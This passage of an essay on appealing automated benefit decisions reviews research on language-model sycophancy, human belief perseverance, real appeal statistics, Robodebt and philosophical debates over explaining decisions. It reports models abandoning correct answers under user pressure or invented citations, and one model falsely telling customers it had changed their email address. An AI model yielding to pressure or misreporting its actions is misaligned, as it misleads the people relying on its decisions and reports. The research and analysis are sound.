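Suppose the council gives Nadia a complete and accurate record, and she finds the rule that exempts her £2,000. She sends in the letter awarding her the back payment and asks the council to reconsider. Her objection is sound, but it helps her only if the decider changes the decision. The council also needs that decider to reject the next applicant's objection, when he has £9,000 in an ordinary savings account and insists just as confidently that the money doesn't count.

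### Stubborn and easily swayed

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* that a model can be both overconfident in its first choice and underconfident when criticized. In their main experiment, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, chose which of two latitudes belonged to a city. The researchers then told it the answer and accuracy of another model, which they had made up, and let it choose again. They showed Gemma its first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

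Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was shown and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the other model disagreed, these rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. In an easier task, the researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with a wrong one, and Gemma dropped the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying its earlier text.

They also compared Gemma's confidence with what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would recommend. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The chance that the model is right falls to

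0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to disagreement about 2.6 times as strongly as the rule recommends. A reaction of that size would take the model in this example from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. Agreement moved Gemma by only about 1.1 times the recommended amount.

If the council shows the model the earlier refusal, the model will be biased towards refusing Nadia again, but if the council hides it, the model might accept almost any objection from a source that sounds reliable.

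Wu found an even stronger tendency to give way. Models chose between two AI answers, and the user then misdescribed their choice. In another version, the user described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving way to this pressure was 91.4%. Many of these models had rejected a false account of their choice, so they could find the original in the conversation but still gave it up.

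### Why giving way isn't the same as being open

If a model drops nine decisions in ten when challenged, the outcome depends on who objects and who speaks last, and hardly at all on anyone's savings, even though the model looks very open to challenge. Nadia objects and gets her money, but so does the applicant with £9,000. If a fraud officer then tells the model that Nadia's award letter looks suspicious, it may well go back to refusing her.

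Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Correction or Manipulation?* by challenging seven models both when they were right and when they were wrong. They picked questions on subjects such as law, health and science that a model had answered the same way four times in a row. A simulated user then pushed the model toward the correct answer if it had been wrong and toward an incorrect one if it had been right, using the same wording in both cases.

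Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave in to the user in 96% to 100% of conversations where the user was wrong, depending on the kind of pressure, and just as often where the user was right. Three small Ministral models gave in to wrong users in 53% to 81% of conversations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro did so in at most 25%, but they also accepted fewer correct objections than the other models.

Basta and colleagues combine the two rates in a score called d′ ("d-prime"), which converts each rate to a position on a bell curve and measures the distance between the two positions. It serves the same purpose as the discrimination score used earlier, but tries to remove the effect of a model's general readiness to concede. A model that concedes equally often to right and wrong users scores 0, and one that concedes to 70% of right users and 16% of wrong ones scores about 1.5. The GPT-6 models scored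 between 1.5 and 1.8. The Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 0.9, and Llama conceded too often for its score to be meaningful.

Forceful wording made little difference. Models were most likely to concede at the first push, and the GPT-6 models conceded less often to stronger statements. Naming a textbook was more effective, even though the user never reported what the book said and invented the citation whenever the user was wrong. It made five of the seven models more likely to concede and four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. An applicant may therefore benefit from an adviser who can cite a source the model can't look up.

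However, none of these users gave a reason, so the experiment measures whether a model can find its own mistake once someone points towards the right answer. Nadia has a rule and a letter, which a model might treat differently.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave models arithmetic problems in which two counters change by fixed rules, then had a user disagree with the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers much more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite view and by 65 when the user only expressed doubt. It mostly found its mistakes by redoing the sum. Under several of the objections, the share of its replies that showed its working rose from 15% to at least 70%.

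Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new working. When the user stated the opposite view, it abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Both models would look sycophantic if judged only by how many answers they changed, but only Haiku was deferring to the user.

Sonnet had a weakness too. In a small follow-up on 21 problems, the researchers gave it a full derivation containing a planted mistake. When the user merely expressed doubt, Sonnet was less likely to give up the wrong answer than when it saw the answer alone. If the council's record includes a neat chain of thought that skips the exemption, showing it to the model during an appeal could make the model less likely to correct the error.

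### When does a second look do more good than harm?

Even a model that prefers to change its wrong decisions can make things worse overall, because it usually has more right decisions to spoil. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give the condition for yes-or-no decisions. If a is the share of first decisions that are correct, reconsidering them raises accuracy only when

rate of reversing wrong decisions ÷ rate of reversing correct ones > a ÷ (1 − a)

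Suppose 90 of the council's 100 refusals are correct. If the model reconsiders all 100 and reverses 30% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones, it fixes three mistakes and makes nine new ones. To break even, it would have to reverse wrong refusals at nine times the rate of correct ones.

Tang and Lin tested five models on 1,989 questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, each with a passage meant to settle the answer. They then told each model that another assistant, a specialist in the field, disagreed. All five became less accurate, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. In a smaller test that included four newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough about which decisions it reversed to avoid losing accuracy.

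The title "specialist" affected decisions by itself. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when the assistant that disagreed was called a specialist, and 10.0% when it had no title. Even when the arguments were identical, the title raised the reversal rate by about 4 to 6 points in three models. Nadia might therefore do better if a housing lawyer signed her letter without changing it.

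But whether reconsidering helps depends on which decisions are challenged. Tang and Lin challenged every answer, whereas in an appeal system, people may be more likely to object when the decision is wrong. Apart from Opus 4.8, the commercial models reversed wrong answers between 1.1 and 2.9 times as often as correct ones. At a ratio of 2.9, a model corrects as many decisions as it spoils when 74% of the challenged decisions were right. Using such a model to recheck every refusal could therefore do harm, even if the council would benefit from using it only on appeals, provided that more than about a quarter of them had merit.

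A model's response to an objection also depends on how many tokens it can use to reply. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had to reply within 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. Accuracy fell slightly under the 96-token limit and rose by 5.7 points under the 1,024-token limit.

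*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Challenges without any content led models to drop correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. Reply length might explain some of this disagreement, but the models and questions differed too. A council shouldn't assume that asking "are you sure?" will uncover a missed exemption.

Some claims are also easier to check than others. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had users repeat a claim over three turns to eight models with reasoning switched off. The models ended up adopting wrong answers to well-known factual questions in 1.3% of conversations. They did so in 29.7% of conversations about logic puzzles where refuting the user required combining at least four clues. In conversations about personal choices, which have no right answer, they endorsed the user's preference 77.0% of the time.

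On the puzzles, most of these concessions came from models that couldn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues set Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna to maximum reasoning, concessions on the hard puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. This is encouraging for the savings rule, which a model can check against the file. It is less encouraging for "exceptional hardship", where more reasoning may only produce a better-written case for whichever side spoke last.

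### Training a model to stand firm

Telling a model not to give in without good reason can make it resist correct objections as well as wrong ones. Basta and colleagues added an instruction to change an answer only if re-examining the question or a checkable fact supported the change. When a user claimed authority, Llama's rate of giving way fell from 97% to 11% for users who were wrong, and from 99% to 38% for users who were right.

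Llama's discrimination, measured by simple subtraction, improved from 2 points to 27. The council might welcome that, but Nadia's chance of correcting a mistake would have dropped by more than half. For GPT-6 Luna, the instruction reduced both kinds of concession without making the model any better at telling sound objections from unsound ones.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) found the same trade-off in 23 open models, which were told that a group of other models all disagreed with them. Each prompt that helped models keep their correct answers also made them less willing to accept corrections. On a test of general knowledge, the strongest previously published prompt raised resistance to wrong groups by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity to right ones by 15.3 points. Asking models to reason before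 answering was the exception. It improved both by 7 to 10 points, but only in subjects where the models could usually work out the answer for themselves.

Training can have the same side effect as prompting. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking task, the trained model gave way 33 points less often than before. But when it was given a passage showing that it was wrong, it also corrected itself about 50 points less often.

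Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) compare stronger models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's conflicting answer 21% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same answer came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. Half of these answers were correct, so rejecting them was not always right. A council that chose the model least likely to fall for a bluff might also choose the one least likely to act on Nadia's award letter.

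Nadia can improve her chances a little by attaching the letter itself instead of just describing it. Ma and colleagues gave four models the same evidence, either as a reference note or as the user's opinion. All four corrected fewer mistakes on average when it came as the user's opinion. For Qwen3-8B, the correction rate fell from 53.7% to 40.0%.

The council can also make some decisions depend on outside confirmation instead of the model's judgment. Basta and colleagues had the same seven models act as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Llama, which had given way on almost every question, never broke this rule in 960 unverified conversations. The council could similarly require a confirmed award letter before its model reverses a refusal. It would still have to check that the reversal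 happened, since Ministral 8B told 20% of verified customers that it had changed the address when it hadn't.

### People who defend their first decision

Research on people has mostly found the opposite fault, which is that they change their minds too little. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them made-up scores. They then revealed that the scores had nothing to do with the students' performance. Students given high scores still rated their own ability more highly than students given low ones. Psychologists call this belief perseverance, and it suggests that a caseworker could accept that the old note is irrelevant and still feel that something is wrong with Nadia's claim.

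Professionals show similar tendencies. Bernd Schünemann and Wolfgang Bandilla gave German criminal judges a simulated trial with mixed evidence. All 17 judges who had first read the investigators' file convicted the defendant, compared with 8 of the 18 who had not. The experiment was small, but it closely resembles the situation of a reviewer who reads the caseworker's refusal before Nadia's letter. Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues (2012) found that family doctors also tended to interpret new information as supporting whichever diagnosis they already favoured.

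People have a further reason to defend a decision when they made it themselves. Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that the banks recognised more of their bad loans after senior managers left. The new managers may have judged the loans more accurately because they hadn't approved them. They may also have wanted to report the losses while they could still blame their predecessors.

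People also make too little use of advice. In a typical study, someone makes an estimate, hears another person's and then gives a final answer. Researchers calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A caseworker who planned to award a £100 hardship grant, heard a colleague suggest £200 and settled on £140 would score 0.4, having moved 40% of the way to the colleague's figure. That is about average, according to Phoebe Bailey and colleagues' 2022 review of such studies. If the two are equally well informed, the caseworker would usually do better to settle on £150, a score of 0.5.

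The 0.4 and Gemma's 2.6 are measured differently, so comparing them doesn't show that people underreact and models overreact. People can also give way too easily. Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that many will deny what is in front of them if everyone else in the room does, and a caseworker may find it hard to contradict her manager. The studies do suggest that Nadia's difficulty with a person is likely to be getting her objection taken seriously at all, while with many models it is that the next person's objection will carry just as much weight.

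Hiding the first decision helps reduce its influence on people, as it did with Gemma. In a 2010 study led by Hani Abujudeh, experienced radiologists reread CT scans without seeing the original reports. They disagreed in some major way with between a quarter and a third of those reports, whether the reports were their own or a colleague's. The second reading wasn't necessarily right, but a radiologist who had started with her own signed report would probably have found less to change.

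### Who wins real appeals?

Americans denied federal disability benefits can usually ask for a reconsideration, in which another examiner at the same state agency reviews the file. About 15% of these requests succeed, according to Social Security Administration figures from the early 2020s. Applicants who lose can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, and judges grant more than half of the claims.

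Much changes between the examiner's review and the judge's. The applicant meets the judge, often brings a lawyer and can add new medical evidence. Months have passed, and her condition may have worsened. Many people with weak claims have also given up by then. Part of the explanation may also be that examiners protect their colleagues and judges don't.

A 2017 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) helps to separate these influences. It estimated that the chance of success for a typical claim could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on which judge heard it. That gap comes from the deciders, since the rules, the hearing and the claim are the same. The GAO also found that applicants with a representative won nearly three times as often as those without one. Representatives help people to collect evidence and present it, which belongs to the institution and would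 matter just as much before a model. (They also turn down weak cases, so the true benefit is probably smaller.)

The pattern is very different in Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. These plans often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that they fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the plans fully or partly overturned 81.7% of the ones appealed. The 2024 figures were similar.

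Here, too, the organisation reviews its own decisions, yet it reverses far more of them than disability examiners do at reconsideration. The rules may account for some of the difference. If a plan refused treatment as medically unnecessary, a doctor who wasn't involved in the first decision has to review it. If the plan still refuses, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer, so a plan gains little by defending a refusal it expects to be overturned. Missing paperwork is another likely cause, since a doctor's office can often win by sending the records it left out the first time.

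### What does an overturn rate show?

Appeals therefore changed only about 10% of the 3.2 million Medicare refusals (0.117 × 0.817), or roughly 306,000. The other 2.9 million or so stayed in place. Nobody knows how many of the 3.2 million were wrong, so the share of wrong refusals that appeals corrected is unknown.

In a 2022 report, the US health department's inspector general reviewed a sample of refusals from large plans in 2019 and judged that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share applied in 2023, plans wrongly refused about 416,000 requests that year. Fewer than one in eight refused patients appealed, and the plans overturned 306,000 refusals as a result. Unless that small group included almost three-quarters of the wrongly refused patients, either many of the overturned refusals must have been defensible on the documents the plans had at the time,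 or the 13% was too low for 2023.

A high overturn rate can therefore come from careless first decisions, from late evidence, or from a small number of appellants who know they will win. A low one can come from accurate decisions or from reviewers who won't listen. In a 2023 lawsuit, patients accused the insurer UnitedHealth of relying on an algorithm with a 90% error rate to cut short their care in nursing homes, because reviewers had reversed about that share of the appealed refusals. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Even if both figures are right, they can't tell us how often the algorithm was wrong about everyone else. (UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions, and it isn't a language model.)

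Judging how well reviewers recognise sound objections would require an independent verdict on a sample of both the appeals they rejected and those they granted. A council could also submit test appeals whose merits it already knew. If it gave its caseworkers and its model the same test appeals, with the same papers and time limit, any difference in the results would be due to whether a caseworker or the model made the decision.

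### When an automated calculation meets an appeal

Two well-known cases show how an institution can defeat sound objections before anyone's reasoning becomes a factor. Neither case involved a language model, and a competent person could have checked the simple arithmetic with a spreadsheet.

In 2011, Idaho's Medicaid programme began using a new formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many people's budgets fell sharply. When they asked why, the state said the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued on their behalf in K.W. v. Armstrong, and a court ordered the state to disclose the formula. The ACLU's experts found that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records before building the formula, because the data were so poor. In 2016, a federal judge ruled that the system violated due process.

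Someone with an excellent objection to her budget could still have lost because she couldn't identify which number was wrong. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* describes a workshop on such systems where a woman with severe physical disabilities spoke about how hard it was to challenge decisions by Idaho's Medicaid agency after it automated its assessments. The workshop's organisers recommend barring contractors from using trade secrecy to block challenges, and letting people raise any legally relevant fact, even if the automated system has no place for it. In Nadia's case, a form with a single box for "total savings" would not meet the second recommendation.

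Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and expanded greatly the next year. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what she had reported while receiving benefits. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden earnings throughout her claim. The government would demand the money back unless she could prove otherwise, often with years-old payslips.

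Some people challenged their debts, and some reviewers agreed with them. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard these appeals, ruled that averaging was not enough to prove a debt, and he repeated the ruling in other cases. The department could have appealed, which might have produced a binding judgment against it, but instead it accepted the result for each person who had won and kept sending the same demands to everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people and their advisers couldn't easily find out that the argument had worked.

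The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The following year, it agreed to refund about A$720 million on 470,000 debts. A royal commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Carney's tribunal recognised a sound objection and reversed the decision, which is what Nadia needs from a reviewer. The failure came afterwards, when the department refused to apply the tribunal's reasoning to people who hadn't appealed. Replacing Carney with the most discerning model available would not have helped them. Nor would a better explanation of each debt, because the debts would have been unlawful even if the letters had described the averaging perfectly.

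### Appeals involving language models

Comparable figures for decisions made with language models are hard to find. Governments and companies rarely say which refusals a model drafted or decided, so even complete appeal records wouldn't show whether people challenge these refusals more often than those made without a model, or win more often when they do.

Models can also help decide appeals, which *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) tests in online commerce. A model reached the right result 70.8% of the time when it worked from the appeal alone, and 87.5% of the time when it also had to specify which facts a reviewer should verify and how.

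Those numbers need the same caution as the Medicare ones. If most of the appeals in a test deserve to succeed, a model can score well by granting nearly every appeal. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often the model granted good appeals and how often it rejected bad ones, and a council choosing a model to hear appeals would need to know both.

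## Should models have to explain themselves better than people do?

European privacy law can entitle Nadia to an explanation of how a model decided her claim, but not of how a caseworker did. Philosophers disagree about whether such a difference is fair. Most were writing about classifiers, which sort or score cases but can't discuss the result, so some of their arguments need adjusting for models that can.

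### The case against a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think that a higher standard for algorithms is hardly ever justified. Their argument has four premises:

1. People can't report the mental processes behind their decisions, and they are often wrong about their own motives.
2. We accept their decisions anyway if they give sensible reasons.
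3. Algorithms can supply reasons of the same kind.
4. How much explanation a decision needs depends on what is at stake, whoever or whatever makes it.

If all four are true, an algorithm shouldn't have to reveal more of its inner workings than a person does.

The second premise draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, we understand her decision without knowing anything about her neurons. Dennett calls explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires the intentional stance, and explaining it by how a system's parts work together the design stance. Zerilli and colleagues know of no case where officials had to explain their decisions from the design stance. For an algorithm, the counterpart to Mary's reason might be a statement of which facts counted most, or of what would have changed the result. An insurer could tell a driver that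 he would have paid less if he had driven less at night.

They support a legal right to an explanation, but they oppose demands like that of a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 proposed delaying some uses of deep neural networks until the networks could explain their decisions thoroughly. During such a delay, people might keep getting worse decisions from officials who can't explain themselves thoroughly either.

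The fourth premise may justify more scrutiny of Nadia's council than it first seems to. One objection is that a single algorithm can decide millions of cases. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that both should meet a high standard. By the same reasoning, a model that decides every claim the council receives deserves closer scrutiny than a caseworker who decides one in fifty.

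They also accept holding AI to a higher standard where it could do much better than people, but they knew of nobody who thought algorithms could be more transparent than people. Kleinberg and his co-authors had come close to saying this a year earlier, since anyone with access to an algorithm can rerun it on altered cases.

### Do people only think they understand human deciders?

Zerilli and colleagues suspect that we ask more of algorithms because we overestimate how transparent people are. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues tested a similar idea in experiments that Young (2022) describes in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*.

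In the first, online participants read about one of three decisions: whether a defendant was likely to reoffend, whether an MRI scan showed disease, or whom to hire after a video interview. Some read that a human expert would decide and others that an algorithm would. They then rated how well they understood the way the expert or algorithm would make the decision. In all three scenarios, those who read about the human expert rated their understanding higher.

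Another group had to explain the process before giving their ratings, which tends to show people how little they know. Their ratings were lower for both the human expert and the algorithm, but the drop was larger for the expert, and in some cases the gap between the two disappeared.

The researchers think that people imagine how they would make a decision and assume that an expert makes it the same way. Two further experiments support this. In one, participants who were told that a non-expert could easily judge the risk of reoffending felt that they understood the expert better, but not the algorithm. In the other, thinking about how they differed from a radiologist made participants feel that they understood the radiologist less well, while thinking about how they differed from an algorithm did not affect how well they felt they understood it.

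These ratings measure how well people feel they understand, and no participant had to predict an actual decision. A participant who loses confidence after trying to explain a radiologist's method might still predict the radiologist's decisions better than the algorithm's. Specialists can also underestimate what people understand. The decision scientists whom Morris and colleagues surveyed expected people to know much less about their own attribute weights than those people actually did.

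Still, the illusion could harm Nadia. If she thinks she knows how a caseworker's mind works, she may accept a letter from the caseworker that she would have questioned if it had come from a model.

Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that it may be harmful to demand more transparency from algorithms that are more accurate than people. Young points out that this conclusion depends heavily on the algorithms being more accurate, which someone has to show separately for hiring, medicine and sentencing.

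### Faults in the design

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for algorithms in two situations, one of which is when a design fault has caused harm. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led the plane's software to push its nose down. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That account leaves out what the engineers needed to fix, a design that let one bad sensor force the nose down.

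Günther and Kasirzadeh start from a point that Zerilli and colleagues accept, that transparency is worth having where it doesn't require giving up too much else. Engineers can often explain an algorithm's design, but neuroscientists can rarely give a comparable account of a person's decision. We also choose how to build algorithms, so we are responsible for them in a way that we aren't for a caseworker's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we should hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency by default, though other considerations can outweigh this, such as the benefits of a useful but opaque system.

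In the other situation, nobody can put the algorithm's reasons into words. Suppose an image classifier detects dogs partly by raising one pixel's value to the seventh power and dividing by the cube of another's. No belief about dogs corresponds to the resulting number. A second program could offer a readable approximation, but nobody could confirm that it matched the classifier's actual computation. The third premise then fails because the classifier has no reasons of the ordinary kind, and the only explanation left is an account of its design.

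The argument about faulty designs carries over well to language models. If the council left the exemption out of its instructions, saying that the model believed all of Nadia's savings counted would be true but not very helpful, because someone needs to look at the instructions.

The argument about inexpressible reasons needs more adjustment, because a language model can always put a reason into words. Dennett holds that attributing a belief to a system should help us predict what it does. So the council could score the model's letters by how well they help readers predict what it would decide if the facts of a case were different. If the letters don't improve those predictions, the model's reasons are no more useful than the classifier's pixels, however well written they are.

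### Unfamiliar mistakes

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, but he denies that we should therefore be equally content with it. He worries about what the hidden processes might lead to. He argues that what matters is how "stable, uniform, and safe" those processes are across a whole class of deciders, and he thinks people score higher on this than AI does.

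Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so we have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly, and their developers give them different data and goals. Hill's extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips because this satisfies its instructions, which no human official would do. A more ordinary worry is that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Hill denies that this wariness is a double standard, because he would be just as wary of a new kind of human whose hidden processes varied as widely and changed as fast.

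Some evidence on language models supports his point about stability. In Gao and colleagues' hiring experiment, the racial preferences of OpenAI's models reversed within about a year. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found a model that was very sensitive to the order of the answers, which a supervisor used to checking caseworkers would be unlikely to look for.

It is harder to say whether uniformity is an advantage. American disability judges, for example, differ widely in how they decide similar claims. A council that uses one version of one model would at least have the same quirks in every decision. Those quirks would be easier to find, but they would also affect more people.

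Hill also worries that plausible explanations will disguise what a system is doing. If they do, requiring the model to write fuller letters could make the problem worse, and his argument better supports testing its decisions.

### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, objects to the claim that people and algorithms are equally opaque. He accepts that people confabulate, but he thinks that someone who gives a reason also commits herself to thinking and acting as a person with that reason would, and others may criticise her if she doesn't. Philosophers call this "mindshaping", and it can make a reason that was false when she gave it become true of her later decisions.

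Suppose the old note decided Nadia's claim, but the caseworker sincerely wrote that the savings did. The next week the caseworker gets a claim from a man with £3,000 in savings and an old refusal on his file. She has put in writing that savings decide these claims, so she has a motive to disregard the refusal, and a colleague who remembers Nadia's letter can object if she doesn't. Her explanation to Nadia is still false, but it helps someone else predict what she will do.

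The commitment could also help Nadia if she appeals. Once Nadia shows that only £5,400 counts, the caseworker loses the only ground she gave for the refusal. The caseworker must then grant the claim or find a new ground, and a reviewer would want to know why she hadn't mentioned it before.

Peters takes some of his evidence from the same research that others use to show how little people know about their choices. In follow-ups to the experiment with swapped photographs, people who chose between the same faces again tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending, even though they had originally rejected it. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a policy statement, then misled some of them into thinking they had supported the opposite view. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for that view. The resulting change in their attitudes persisted a week later, especially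 among those who had given reasons.

This is good evidence that defending a choice can make people more attached to it, but weaker evidence that they apply the same reason to other choices. A man who praises the dark hair of a woman he didn't originally choose may keep choosing her photograph later without coming to prefer dark hair in general. Someone trying to predict a caseworker's decisions needs the caseworker's stated reasons to apply to new cases.

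Greater attachment to a choice can make people more predictable, but it can also make them harder for a challenger to persuade. If a clerical error turned Nadia's grant into a refusal and the caseworker then defended the refusal in a letter, the caseworker might become more convinced that refusing was right.

Peters relies mainly on everyday experience for the step to new cases. If a recruiter rejects one applicant for lack of experience and soon afterwards ignores the same gap in another's CV, colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. He argues that they wouldn't do so unless they took her stated reason as a commitment. Such accusations are fairly rare, so he infers that people usually live up to the reasons they give.

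Peters's view also suggests a reply to Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that we shouldn't ask more of algorithms just because nobody can sack or fine them. They say punishment is there to stop people from giving in to temptations that machines don't have. If Peters is right, the prospect of criticism or punishment also makes people's explanations more reliable, which gives us a reason to trust a caseworker's explanation that we don't have for a decision-maker that faces neither.

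Peters also argues that an opaque intuition can begin as reasoning and become a habit. A doctor who can no longer say why she is sure of a diagnosis may have learned reasons in training that other doctors had checked, and since forgotten them. He contrasts such intuitions with systems that find their own patterns in data, but grants that people absorb prejudices in the same way as they absorb good rules. The contrast is weaker for language models, because developers train them partly on people's judgements.

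### Who checks the next decision?

Accusations of inconsistency could also be rare because nobody is in a position to make them. Each of the caseworker's letters goes to a different applicant, and Nadia will never see the letter to the man with £3,000. The caseworker's colleagues have their own files. Nobody challenged the San Diego judges' account of their sentencing until researchers compared it with the court files.

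The reason also has to be specific enough that a later decision could contradict it. If a caseworker refuses a hardship claim because "your savings are above £6,000", she contradicts that reason if she ignores the same savings in the next claim. "Your circumstances are not exceptional" is compatible with nearly any decision she makes next. In the construction-job experiment, each student made only one choice, so nobody could catch any of them being inconsistent.

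Some decision-makers never have to act consistently with a stated reason. Jurors usually give no reasons, and their role ends after the verdict. Under Robodebt, Australia's government accepted each of Terry Carney's rulings but ignored his reasoning in the next case.

Peters could accept all of these examples, because he claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than algorithmic ones. He expects the advantage to be greatest in fields such as medicine and law, where people check one another's work. But then the advantage comes largely from the checking. A caseworker whose decisions nobody compares may be no more bound by her reasons than the classifiers Peters had in mind.

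Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) would have auditors compare the reasons given to different people. In their invented example, a bank's model rejects Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, because his score is below 720. It rejects similar white applicants only when they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so Sam can't tell from his rejection letter that anything is wrong. An auditor who reads many letters side by side can see the inconsistency without examining the model's computation. The same audit would work on caseworkers if they state their thresholds.

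### A model that rereads its reasons

Peters is writing about pairs of programs, in which one makes the decision and a simpler one explains it afterwards. The explaining program has no influence on the deciding program. If it could force the decisions to match its explanations, he adds, the council would lose the accuracy it bought the more complex system for, and might as well use the simple one alone.

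A language model doesn't fit this description because the same system makes the decision and explains it, and the explanation becomes part of the text it uses to generate whatever it writes next. In Wu's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 accepted far fewer false accounts of its choice when it had written out its reasons. Written reasons can therefore keep a model from changing its position for the rest of a conversation.

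Models don't necessarily stick to a choice for long. Most of Wu's models abandoned theirs when a user pressed them. And the model normally handles the case of the man with £3,000 in a new conversation that doesn't include Nadia's letter. The reason it gave her, however sensible, isn't carried over to his case unless someone adds it.

The council could put it there by keeping a file of past reasons and adding the relevant ones to each new claim. It would then have to find out whether they make any difference. Suppose it has 200 test claims from people whose savings are below the limit, who qualify in every other way and who have an old refusal on file. The model wrongly refuses 40% of them when it sees no earlier letters, and 10% when it sees its own letter to Nadia giving savings as the deciding factor. Then

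regulating effect = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points

If the rate stays at 40%, the letter to Nadia doesn't help anyone predict the next decision. The council should also try an equally long letter about something else, as a control. It could run a similar test on caseworkers by having half of them write reasons for one batch of claims before they decide the next.

The council would also need to check that a good objection can still change the model's decision. A file of past reasons would make matters worse if it made the model stick to a misreading of the exemption. The experiments with swapped choices suggest that people who give reasons face the same danger.

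One objection is that a model which follows its old letters is only obeying instructions, whereas a person who stands by her word takes responsibility for it. That difference matters if we want to blame someone, but it matters less to the next applicant, who mainly needs the stated reason to be a good guide to the decision.

*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* is more permissive, arguing that only the quality of a justification counts, since a person's real motives are hidden too. This is right about the missed exemption, where Nadia can check the reason against the rulebook. But a good justification in one letter doesn't show that the model will treat the next applicant the same way. Peters explains that people might assume it does because they are used to reasons from people who try to live up to them. He therefore wants people to know when a system making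 decisions about them can't do this, even though the warning could make them distrust an accurate decision. Nadia's council should give that warning if its model never sees its earlier letters.

### What the organisation owes

Peters compares one person with one algorithm and sets aside systems that combine the two. A council usually combines them. If a manager adopts the model's reason as policy, applicants can hold the council to that reason regardless of what happens inside the model.

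Jocelyn Maclure places the duty to explain automated decisions on the organisations that make them. He draws on John Rawls's idea of public reason, roughly that people who disagree about religion and morality should justify their use of power over one another in terms they could all reasonably accept. Maclure concludes that the law should require these organisations to show that they can explain and justify decisions that affect people's rights, opportunities or wellbeing.

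Maclure rejects the excuse that human minds are opaque too, because it compares a network with an isolated brain. People reason within institutions, where others question them and can correct them. Peters agrees that this matters, but thinks Maclure concedes too much about individuals, because they can regulate themselves by their reasons even without an institution.

Maclure allows for social and institutional solutions, and often trusts them more than technical ones, so his argument doesn't require the model itself to become more transparent. A council could do much to meet the duty by letting Nadia put her case to someone who applies the rules afresh, whether a caseworker or a model refused her.

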